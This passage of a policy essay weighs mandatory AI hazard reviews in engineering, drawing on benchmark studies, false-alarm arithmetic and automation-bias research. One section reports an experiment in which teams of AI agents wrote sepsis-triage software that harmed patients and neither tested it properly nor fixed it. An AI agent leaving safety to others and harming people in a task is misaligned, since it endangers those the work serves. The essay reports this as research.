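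Goal-setting law can also end up requiring a tool that no rule mentions. British courts read "reasonably practicable" to mean that a firm must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk, and Australian law uses similar words. According to Mondaq's *Is AI Raising The Bar On Your WHS Obligations?*, an article for Australian employers, the standard will rise as AI safety controls become established, and failing to use them may one day be a breach of duty. After a serious accident with a shuttle car in a coal mine, Queensland's mine safety regulator told site executives to evaluate extra controls, particularly AI or infrared cameras. Bloomfield expects a similar change in safety engineering, where people must now justify using AI but will in future have to justify not using it.

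This is a serious alternative to a mandate, because the duty expands as evidence for the tools improves and nobody has to predict how good they will be. Its weakness is that a firm has to raise the question itself. Watson Grinding, which had no real hazard programme, was unlikely to ask whether AI had become a reasonably practicable way to find hazards. A court might have asked that question after the explosion. Inspectors can ask it earlier, but only at the firms they visit.

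HSE's current work also gives it a reason to wait. In 2026/27 it plans to publish guidance on how existing law applies to AI and to study "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a tool do one's thinking, in major-hazard industries. If the study shows that engineers' judgement declines, a mandate already in force would have spread the problem to every firm. *Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety* (2026), from the Process Safety Report, a newsletter for chemical and energy engineers, is subtitled "Assistance Without Abdication", which suggests that some practitioners are comfortable with a middle position in which AI helps engineers but does not take over their responsibility.

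### Tools that change faster than rules

A rule fixes a method, but AI tools change from month to month. If a legislature had required the HAZOP assistant of 2024, which could not read diagrams, engineers might still be typing out descriptions of their plants even though newer models can read the diagrams. If a rule names a product, as Honolulu's does, the supplier can change what the law requires by replacing the model inside the product, without any decision by an official.

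Supporters can answer that safety law already prescribes methods for studying hazards, and engineers have still developed new ones. The 1992 US process safety rule names several acceptable methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, but it also allows an equivalent, so a firm that prefers a newer method can argue that it is equivalent.

The comparison with HAZOP is imperfect. HAZOP is a defined procedure, and an inspector can read the resulting table to see whether the team followed it. A rule requiring "AI review" would specify only the kind of tool, so both a poor model and an excellent one would satisfy it. A better rule would specify the task, for instance by requiring a firm to identify every vessel that a proposed change could cut off from its pressure relief. Regulators would then need a way to test whether a tool does the task well.

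Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models have absorbed common patterns of failure, engineers could be given those patterns as a checklist. A rule written around the task would have to let a firm use the checklist if it worked as well, which is close to HSE's position. Supporters of a mandate would need to show that the software does something the checklist can't. The most likely example is checking every connection in a large set of drawings after every change, which no engineer has time to do.

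### Paperwork and small firms

Many engineers would expect a compulsory review to become another form approved with blanks in it, like the one at Williams. A finding that names a particular reboiler and valve is harder to dismiss than a general question, which is the best reason for making someone answer it. But the engineer can paste the finding into a language model and get a plausible answer in seconds. Written reasons used to be some evidence that a person had thought about the problem, because even inventing them took effort, but that is no longer true. A rule could require something harder to invent, such as the load calculation, a test result or a photograph of the lock on the valve. That would help, though it would also mean more work for honest engineers.

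The extra work would weigh most on small firms. The time spent answering findings grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects, so large and small firms bear that part about equally. The time spent choosing a tool, learning it and setting up the records is closer to fixed. If it took 80 hours a year, an invented figure, it would use 1.6 percent of all working time in a firm of three engineers who each work 1,700 hours, and less than 0.02 percent in a firm of 300. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures, which is a gap in the case on both sides.

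The simplest remedy is to exempt small projects, as Singapore does with its compulsory platform. But the exemption should depend on the hazard, not the size of the firm, because a small firm can run a dangerous process, as Watson Grinding did. In Britain, according to LegalVision's *What Are An Employer's Core Health And Safety Duties?*, employers of every size must assess their risks, but only those with five or more employees must record the assessment. A similar rule here would require very small firms to run the tool but not to answer its findings in writing, though nobody could then tell whether they had read them. Alternatively, a regulator could give small firms a free tool and help them use it. This is probably the most useful thing it could do for them, but it would put many firms on the same software.

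### One blind spot for a whole industry

If a few suppliers' models review everyone's designs, a flaw those models miss may go unnoticed everywhere. Suppose 100 plants have the same hidden flaw, and any review has a one in ten chance of missing it. With separate, independent reviewers, about 90 plants find the flaw, and the other ten will probably hear about it from them. If all 100 plants use one tool that responds to the flaw the same way each time, there is a nine in ten chance that every plant finds it and a one in ten chance that none does. On average ten plants miss the flaw in both cases, but with the shared tool there may be nobody to warn them. Real tools vary a little from run to run and plants' drawings differ, so the actual result lies somewhere between these two cases.

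The nuclear industry shows how quickly firms might converge on the same tool. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA, an assistant that combines the industry's operating records with models that the start-up Atomic Canyon trained on public NRC documents. NIVA's first tools answer questions and look up operating experience, and a troubleshooting tool is in development, so it is not a hazard reviewer. But a compulsory review would give firms a strong reason to buy whatever tool other firms and their regulator already accepted.

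Using two suppliers helps less than it might seem to. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to look for weaknesses in the published claims of an engineering project, then estimated the total number of weaknesses with a method biologists use to count fish. The method assumes that the more two independent searches overlap, the fewer items there probably are in total. If each model lists 20 weaknesses and 10 are on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40. If 16 are on both, it is 25. But Bloomfield warns that models share training data, which makes them agree more often than independent searchers would. The estimate is then too low, and the search looks more complete than it is. He regards his own estimates as only a hint of an approach, not as meaningful figures.

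Engineers share blind spots too, because they read the same codes and textbooks, and their firms hire the same consultants to lead hazard studies. After one accident, a supplier can correct a shared tool for every plant at once, whereas retraining thousands of engineers takes years. The objection becomes serious when engineers stop searching for hazards themselves, because the industry then relies on one search instead of many different ones. A rule could reduce that danger by letting firms choose among tools and requiring suppliers to report the hazards their tools have missed.

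### Which facts would change minds

Part of the disagreement is about whether the state or the firm should choose the method, which no experiment will settle. Much of the rest depends on facts, such as whether review tools find serious hazards that a competent team with a good checklist would miss, without raising too many false alarms. If they don't, the case for a mandate fails, and HSE loses nothing by waiting. It also matters whether engineers search less carefully when they know a tool will follow, and whether making them finish their own analysis first prevents this. If it does, the best argument for banning automated reviews fails, though the argument for banning automated drafting would remain. Supporters of a mandate also need to know whether inspectors can tell a considered answer from a generated one, and whether different suppliers' tools miss different things.

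## Whether AI reviews find hazards that engineers miss

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether AI reviews find hazards that engineers miss. Such a test would give the same designs to two groups of competent engineers, one with a reviewing tool and one with only a good checklist, and count the serious hazards each group found. Researchers have mostly measured how closely an AI system's hazard analysis matches one that experts have already written, which is easier. One team has counted the hazards that AI added to the experts' lists, which is closer to what supporters of a mandate need to know.

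### Matching the experts' worksheet

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and Google's Gemini the same process diagram and prompt. Each model wrote a complete HAZOP worksheet alone, and the researchers compared it with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 percent on F1, a similarity measure that is high only when most of the AI's text has a counterpart in the experts' text and vice versa. However, only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios the models wrote were valid.

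Both results can be true, probably because so much of a HAZOP worksheet is standard wording. A row that reads "more level, inlet valve stuck open, tank overflows, fit an alarm" looks much like an expert's row even if the valve it names is on the outlet and could never fill the tank. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, so somewhere between 7 and 13 of them were valid and an engineer would have to pick those out. The models also proposed mostly procedural safeguards. At Geismar, a procedural safeguard would have been an instruction to keep the valves open instead of a relief valve on each reboiler.

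Even a perfect match with the experts' list would not show that a tool finds hazards the experts miss. Suppose experts list 20 hazards at a plant and overlook one, a vessel that a new valve can cut off from its pressure relief. A tool that returns the same 20 hazards scores 100 percent. A tool that also returns the overlooked vessel scores about 98 percent because the extra finding is not on the experts' list, even though finding missed hazards is the result that would justify a mandate.

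The same problem affects reports of complete agreement. *Application of large language models as decision support tools* compared Perplexity Pro, a commercial AI research tool, with an experienced occupational physician at a construction and facility management company of about 200 people. Their risk assessments agreed completely, but both could have missed the same hazards.

Some researchers ask experts to judge the AI's output directly. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, prompted a model in several steps, with worked examples, to study a deployable system for producing water. People who knew the system then reviewed the output for accuracy, usefulness and coverage. Accuracy is easier to judge than coverage, because a reviewer can read a row and decide whether it is right, but finding missing rows takes a separate search.

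*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system at the Technical University of Denmark that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. Few industrial HAZOP studies are available to check its output against, so Liang and Sin compare different versions of the system and ask experts for their opinion. If an expert needed three minutes to check each row, checking them all would take about ten hours.

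Other results are similarly mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites two studies. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 percent of a model's answers on hazard analysis, and Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA studies unaided and found weaknesses in both. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), which starts from reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, shows that the choice of prompt and model materially affects how valid and realistic the scenarios are. A validity rate therefore describes one model with one prompt, and a firm that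 buys a different tool should expect a different rate.

### Hazards the experts had not listed

The best evidence that AI can add to expert reviews comes from radiotherapy. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based program that outlines tumours and organs on a scan and plans the treatment. Experts had already done two failure mode and effects analyses of the program, one listing 68 ways it could fail and the other 290. A team of medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers then asked four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for failures that the experts had missed.

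The models proposed 190 hazards. The team discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that neither earlier study had listed. Without looking at the AI's own scores, the team then rated each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three numbers. Only three scored above 125, the level that an earlier study had treated as high risk. In the highest-scoring hazard, at 360 (8 × 5 × 9), a user skips the quality checks because the software seems to have done them already. In one of the other two, everyone assumes that a colleague has checked the plan, and in the other, nobody has the job of checking the outlines.

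Adding three serious risks to those found by two earlier expert studies is a real gain for a system that treats cancer patients. Two groups of users in South Africa thought the risks plausible, but said their own safeguards made them unlikely. However, one of the earlier FMEAs had already listed the omission of quality checks. Nair and colleagues count the new version separately because its cause is confusion about roles, while the cause of the earlier one was too much trust in the machine. Another team might have treated the two versions as the same risk and counted only two serious additions.

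The study also had no comparison group. The team members had each worked with the program for at least three years, and they steered the models through repeated prompts. They might have found some of the 79 without AI if they had spent the same time looking again. The study shows that experienced people working with AI can extend an old analysis, but not how much the AI contributed.

Even deciding whether a hazard is new can be difficult. The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compares analyses by different models, and its original method reported total disagreement where the models had used different names for the same controller. When the developers matched by meaning instead of by shared words, the measured overlap rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. A reviewing tool could easily look much better than it is if differently worded hazards are counted as new.

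### Telling serious findings from minor ones

If a rule requires written answers only to serious findings, and the tool's ratings determine which findings are serious, those ratings matter as much as the tool's ability to find hazards.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such ratings on 3,000 cases from real car projects. In every case, the car's motor delivers unrequested drive force, but traffic, weather and speed vary. Under the carmakers' standard, ISO 26262, the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability together determine a risk class. The lowest class, QM, requires only ordinary quality management. Classes A to D have progressively stricter safety requirements, but no case in this collection is rated above C. Two engineers checked each case independently and agreed about 90 percent of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

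The researchers gave nine models three worked examples each and scored them by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. If 90 of 100 cases are QM and ten are class C, a model that calls everything QM is right 90 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47 because it scores 0.95 on QM and zero on class C. In the real test, the best macro-F1 for risk class was 0.261, from GPT-5.5, and the highest accuracy of any model was 53 percent.

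The nine models together wrongly put 14.9 percent of the class A, B and C cases into QM when asked only for an answer, and 41.0 percent when asked to write out their reasoning first. For class C alone, the figure rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent. A regulator might want a reviewing tool to show its reasoning so that inspectors can follow it, but in this test asking for reasoning made the models dismiss more of the dangerous cases.

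The models' scores only partly support Wu and colleagues' claim that the models describe hazards plausibly. The models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk, but none scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the causal chain leading to the hazardous event. They often left out details that changed the danger, and misjudged whether a driver could still avoid the crash.

Models do better when the scale is simpler and the prompt spells out its rules. For industrial machines, ISO 13849 uses a chart with three two-way choices: whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are seldom or often exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. These choices determine the required performance level, from a to e, which sets how reliable the protective controls must be. In a test of six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompts that contained the chart's rules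 gave near-perfect results on hazards written in the standard's style, and stayed reliable when engineers described the hazards in their own words. Models that reasoned freely without the rules gave erratic results. Cars are probably harder because their standard has more grades and depends on fine judgements about traffic.

AI risk ratings can also be too high or too low. In the radiotherapy study, the AI's average risk score for the 79 new failures was 110, against 36 from the experts. By contrast, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared how five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and 50 security professionals rated cybersecurity scenarios from 0 to 10. The models consistently gave lower ratings. The professionals' ratings are opinions too, so this comparison also measures only agreement. Still,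 it would be unwise to correct a tool by always adding or subtracting a few points.

A rule could require written answers based on how severe the outcome would be, so that a possible death would need an answer even if it were judged unlikely. In the car cases, the models were considerably better at rating severity (best macro-F1 0.51) than controllability (0.22). Such a rule would produce more findings to answer, because a great many engineering errors could conceivably kill someone.

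### How much newer models help

Most of these tests used old models. GPT-4o, which Lee and colleagues tested, came out in May 2024. The clearest comparison between GPT-4o and its successors comes from Idaho National Laboratory, though it covers drafting documents rather than searching for hazards. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool running on GPT-4o to write one chapter of a reactor safety document. The chapter described a hypothetical small gas-cooled reactor inside a real test building designed for reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat.

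The draft contained the kinds of error that would also undermine a review. The source document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the tool wrote 10,500. It gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, which is typical of larger reactors of this general type. It also included emergency core cooling and boric acid control, which belong to other designs. When the researchers relaxed the relevance threshold for source passages, the tool added many features that are common in nuclear plants but that the source documents did not clearly support.

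Safety analysts who reviewed the chapter estimated that starting from it would save about half the usual writing time, but nobody timed the work. The project team also had two newer chatbots write one section from the same prompt and scored all three versions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
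| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceable sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Both newer models gave the correct leak rate, but GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. An engineer could have checked every figure in that draft, found no errors, and still not noticed that a safety system was missing. Claude described the system's voting logic and what triggers a shutdown. One section is a very small sample, but the size of the improvement suggests that the 19 to 37 percent validity of the HAZOP scenarios is weak evidence about current tools.

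The car ratings give less reason for optimism, because that test included GPT-5.5 and the results were still poor. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which compares it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None of these hazard tests covers either of these newer models. They may well do much better, but a legislature would need someone to rerun the tests before relying on that.

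### How many warnings are real

Dangerous proposals are rare in most firms, so even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of a firm's 1,000 engineering proposals are dangerous. A tool that flags 80 percent of the dangerous proposals and 10 percent of the others would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
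| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings are real, about one in seven. If two of the 1,000 proposals were dangerous, about one warning in 63 would be real. An engineer who has dismissed 60 false alarms in a row may not read the next warning carefully.

The tool could still be well worth using. If each warning takes 15 minutes to answer, the firm spends 28.5 hours in total, or less than two hours for each dangerous proposal caught. If each warning requires a day of new calculations, the firm spends about a week for each dangerous proposal caught and has a strong reason to dismiss warnings quickly. Cutting false alarms from 10 percent to 2 percent would leave about 36 warnings, of which 16 would be real. Raising the detection rate from 80 to 90 percent would catch only two more dangerous proposals.

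The table doesn't show which hazards the engineers would have found on their own. They might already catch 15 of the 20, for example. If the tool's misses are independent of theirs, it should catch about four of the remaining five. If it mostly detects the same textbook hazards as they do, it might add only one. Its detection rate is 80 percent in both cases, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure for a tool that found almost nothing the engineers had missed.

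The assumed 10 percent false-alarm rate is also too low for present tools, which usually list possible hazards for every proposal. At the validity rates in the HAZOP test, practically every list would contain false alarms. A tool can achieve a low rate only by deciding which findings are serious enough to report, so the calculation depends on severity ratings, which are difficult for models.

### Measuring what a tool misses

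Nobody can prove before a plant opens that a review has found every hazard. Siddique defines the quality of an analysis as the number of safety-critical issues it identifies divided by the number that exist. The number that exist is hard to establish because some ways of failing come to light only in accidents, perhaps years after the design is complete, and companies rarely share incident records for fear of liability. Experts can't supply a definitive list either. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers analysing the same system would draw five different fault trees, the diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes.

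A tool can guarantee a more limited kind of completeness. For every control action in its diagram, the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates a blank for each of the four ways the action can be unsafe. The model must fill each blank with a hazard or explain why none applies. This protects against careless gaps, but it covers only what is in the diagram, and the new valves were missing from the 2001 diagrams at Geismar.

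Researchers can plant known defects and count how many a tool catches. *Patient safety in the 'Room of Horrors' simulation* describes this method in nursing. The researchers set up a patient's room with 11 deliberate hazards and recorded how many of 30 students, 30 new nurses and 30 experienced nurses noticed each one. Most noticed a clamped urine bag, but many missed that the patient was still receiving acetaminophen (paracetamol) despite raised liver enzymes, because they had to connect the drug with the blood test.

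An engineering version of such a test could use approved designs with flaws added, such as a wrong unit, a missing relief valve or a changed load path like the one at the Hyatt Regency. Some designs should stay unaltered to measure false alarms. Engineers using the tool, engineers using a checklist and the tool alone could each review the same set. The results would show whether the tool catches defects that engineers miss, which studies of agreement can't show. Many of the flaws should take two steps of reasoning to find, because a test made up of obvious flaws would overstate how well every group performs.

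The number of planted flaws also matters. If a tool finds 40 out of 50, its true detection rate for such flaws could plausibly be from about 67 to 89 percent. Even if it finds all 50, it might still miss about 6 percent of similar flaws in later use. The result also covers only the kinds of flaw that test writers thought to plant, which might well not include the interaction that caused the Moerdijk explosion.

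Written tests are a cheaper way to check whether models recognize hazards. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* uses 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, and concludes that models fall far short of the reliability that safe laboratory work requires. But a multiple-choice question lists the right answer among its options, so it doesn't test whether a model can find an unlisted hazard in a set of drawings.

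Past accidents can also serve as test cases. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models the background of 19 published radiotherapy incidents and asked for the root causes. But finding the cause of a known accident is easier than noticing a danger in a proposal that looks fine. A fairer test would supply only documents that existed before the accident, and would use unpublished accidents, because a model's training data may include the famous ones.

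### When the AI reviews its own recommendation

All of this assumes that the tool reviews somebody else's work. An AI system that reviews its own recommendation is likely to repeat the mistakes it made when drafting. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are dangerous. A separate reviewer that catches 80 percent misses four. If the system reviews its own work and half of the 20 come from a misunderstanding it still has, it misses all ten of those and, at the same 80 percent rate, two of the other ten, so 12 get through.

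Adding a review step did not remove this problem in the Idaho drafting tool. The tool divided the work among several software agents, including review agents, all running on GPT-4o, but the wrong leak rate still reached the final text. Some of the fault may lie with the software, an early version that cut some of the agents' exchanges short and had no working function for checking the whole document.

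*Who Analyses the Analyser?* tested self-review more deliberately. The tool's developers had written 29 rules for such tools. Of these, 21 govern the analysis (for example, do not invent safety standards) and eight govern the machinery around it (for example, log every request to the model). They then had the tool analyse its own design to see whether it would arrive at the same rules. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 working together, it recovered 18 of the 21 analysis rules and all eight machinery rules. With a weaker pair of models, it recovered 12 analysis rules and three machinery rules.

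These figures measure how well the tool rediscovers its developers' own rules, and a program counts a rule as found when certain words appear in the text. They do not measure whether the tool can find hazards that its developers overlooked. The tool raised the most hazards of this kind when the developers gave it no rules. They also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

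The more reassuring part of the design is a set of eight checks written in ordinary code, which look for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and broken links between hazards and constraints. The tool will not issue a PDF or email the report until the errors are fixed or an engineer has recorded a reason for overriding them. These checks are not subject to the language model's mistakes, but they test only the form of the analysis, so they would have passed a clear, well-referenced but false statement that each Hyatt connection still carried one walkway.

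A model might also be too generous when grading work that resembles its own. Wu and colleagues checked for this in the car study, where a Qwen model graded descriptions written by other Qwen models. When GPT-5.5 graded the same descriptions, the two graders agreed with human experts almost equally well, which is good evidence against strong favouritism in grading. But both graders were given an expert's answer, which a model reviewing a new design would not have.

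Splitting the work among several agents can introduce another weakness, because each agent may leave the overall safety of the design to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. The main task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep average costs to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both.

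Teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, wrote software that caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two other models. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system on real data, to notice that it was harming patients and to fix the problem when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

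Srinivasan and colleagues then tried having agents review one another's work, assigning a separate reviewer to each programmer, and having the manager review everything. None of these remedies reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the complete system, with the power to change any part of it.

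The experiment differs from hazard analysis because its agents already knew about both the safety and the cost concerns they had to choose between. All the agents were Claude models. On another task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview teams were only three points worse than a single agent, and diffused responsibility explained less of the difference. So a good result on one kind of work does not guarantee a good result on another.

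Even so, an AI system could easily satisfy a rule that merely required it to "review" its own recommendation without doing a useful review. Suppose an AI assistant had suggested the two short hanger rods. A reviewer that received only the assistant's summary might read that the rods were equivalent and have no reason to add up the loads. A useful reviewer would need the drawings and responsibility for the whole load path.

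## Whether a required review makes engineers check less

A tool that finds real hazards can still make a design less safe if engineers search less carefully because of it. For example, it might find three hazards the engineers would have missed, while they miss four they would otherwise have found. Psychologists have studied this kind of trade-off for decades, first with pilots and later with doctors. Nobody appears to have studied it with engineers analysing hazards, or to have compared mandatory and optional use of a tool, so all the evidence about a mandate is indirect.

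### Two errors and two habits

Guerra and Khlaaf worry about automation bias, or misplaced trust in machines. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an omission error) or to follow the machine when it is wrong (a commission error). Suppose a tool had compared the Hyatt Regency's two sets of drawings and reported that the load on the fourth-floor connections had doubled, but missed that those connections were too weak under either arrangement. An engineer who restored the single rod and checked nothing else would have made an omission error. If the tool had instead rated the doubling as minor, an engineer who left it alone for that reason, even though the weights were in the project file, would have made a commission error.

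Omission errors, in which engineers overlook a hazard because the tool didn't flag it, are a bigger worry for a required review than wrong findings. The engineer or a colleague can dispute a wrong finding because it appears in the report, but a report with no findings looks the same whether the design is safe or the tool can't detect the fault.

Both errors become more likely as people get used to a machine. Complacency is a decline in how closely people monitor a machine that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the monitoring for their attention. Most engineering offices roughly fit that description. Learned carelessness develops when people's checks keep turning out to be unnecessary. An engineer who double-checks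 19 of the tool's reports and finds nothing wrong will reasonably conclude that double-checking wastes time. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on nuclear reviews, warns that an aid that is right 95 percent of the time may do the most harm after users have reached that conclusion.

### Pilots and students

The best-known experiment, reported by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of computerised airliners in simulated flights. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine when the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help to confirm a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire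 and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Some of those pilots may have acted more sensibly than their questionnaires suggest, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and a real fire needs immediate action. An engineer with a week to answer a finding isn't under that time pressure. The gap between what the pilots said they would do and what they did is still a reason to be wary of any rule that relies on engineers promising to treat the tool's output critically.

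Skitka measured omission errors more directly in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge reached its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events. Skitka told them that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

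On average, students without the aid missed 3 percent of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41 percent. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

They did this even though they underestimated the machine, guessing on average that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. Students who saw the aid as a way to hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Telling engineers that a tool makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to keep them checking.

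The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided students. The aid's help on the many events it announced correctly outweighed the harm on the few it got wrong.

### When engineers check less and still find more

The same thing could happen with hazard reviews. The hypothetical firm described earlier has 20 dangerous proposals, and its engineers would catch 15 of them unaided. Suppose a tool catches 12 of the 20, and the engineers recognise all 12 warnings as real. If they search the rest as carefully as before, they catch three-quarters of the remaining eight, which is six, for a total of 18.

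In Skitka's experiment, the aid cut students' detection of unannounced events from 97 percent to 59 percent, a fall of about two-fifths. If the engineers' detection fell by the same proportion, they would catch fewer than four of the remaining eight hazards, and the total caught would be 15.7. The firm would have paid for the tool and for answering its findings to catch less than one additional hazard. If the engineers' detection fell by more than half, the firm would catch fewer hazards than it did without the review.

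A better tool that catches 16 of the 20 hazards leaves the firm ahead even if its engineers stop searching altogether. But the four remaining hazards would be the kinds the tool is bad at finding, and no engineer would be looking for them, so a blind spot shared by the whole industry would become dangerous.

If a required review makes engineers check less, the effect on safety therefore depends on how much the tool finds. A mandate is riskiest when engineers trust a mediocre tool. Most of the AI's scenarios in the HAZOP tests were invalid, which suggests that mediocre tools have been common.

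### Doctors working with AI

Medicine has the largest body of controlled experiments on people who work with AI. Stein summarises a 2023 randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases of hospital patients. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its advice, accuracy was 9.1 points below the baseline, an improvement over unexplained biased advice that was too small to distinguish from chance.

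The harm from wrong advice was thus about two and a half to four times as large as the benefit from right advice. If a clinician received both kinds and their effects simply averaged out, the AI would help overall as long as less than about a fifth of its advice was biased.

The harm can be much larger when people have just learned to trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Senior engineers would probably resist a wrong finding better than junior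 ones, but these results give no reason to think they would be immune.

A good AI system causes much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI, and they did worse with it in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 percent. In 12 of those 32, they had been right alone and adopted the AI's wrong answer.

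The figure is low more because the AI was accurate than because the pathologists resisted its mistakes. The AI was wrong in 120 observations, and in 81 of those the pathologists had made the same mistake without it. That leaves at most 39 in which the AI could have led a pathologist to abandon a right answer, and it did so in 12, or about three in ten. The 81 shared mistakes also matter for hazard review, because a tool that makes the same mistakes as its users falsely reassures them.

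Trials with language models have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two: in the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and in the later one it improved their decisions about patient care but took more time. In a trial in working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had an AI's report from those of physicians who didn't. This is decent evidence that the physicians weren't copying the AI, but weaker evidence about omission errors, because a note doesn't show which questions the doctor failed to ask.

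Laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found none. An engineer of record has a great deal at stake, so Skitka's 41 percent is probably too high for a careful engineer reviewing a pressure vessel, though perhaps not for a tired one who has already reviewed dozens of routine changes that month.

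### Reviews that take months

Stein, who directs nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, asks how far these results apply to nuclear regulators. A pilot has seconds to decide and a doctor has minutes, but a licensing review can last for years. Stein grants that the extra time helps. Several layers of staff can catch an error that one person misses, and having to justify a decision in writing makes people engage with the evidence, provided they do more than copy the AI's reasoning.

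According to Stein, slow work also has its own risks. Reviewers may get so used to a reliable tool that they assume nothing is wrong when it flags nothing. They are tempted to accept the tool's summary because the documents are so long. Staff who never do a check by hand may forget how. Each member of a team may assume that a colleague has verified the output.

Stein acknowledges that direct evidence is limited because regulators have hardly begun to use such tools, and describes the paper as anticipating problems before they become routine. The inference that habituation would develop over months is extrapolated from experiments that mostly lasted minutes or hours. The inference about skill loss has some support from aviation. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports that pilots who rely too heavily on automation can lose the thinking skills they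 need in unexpected situations.

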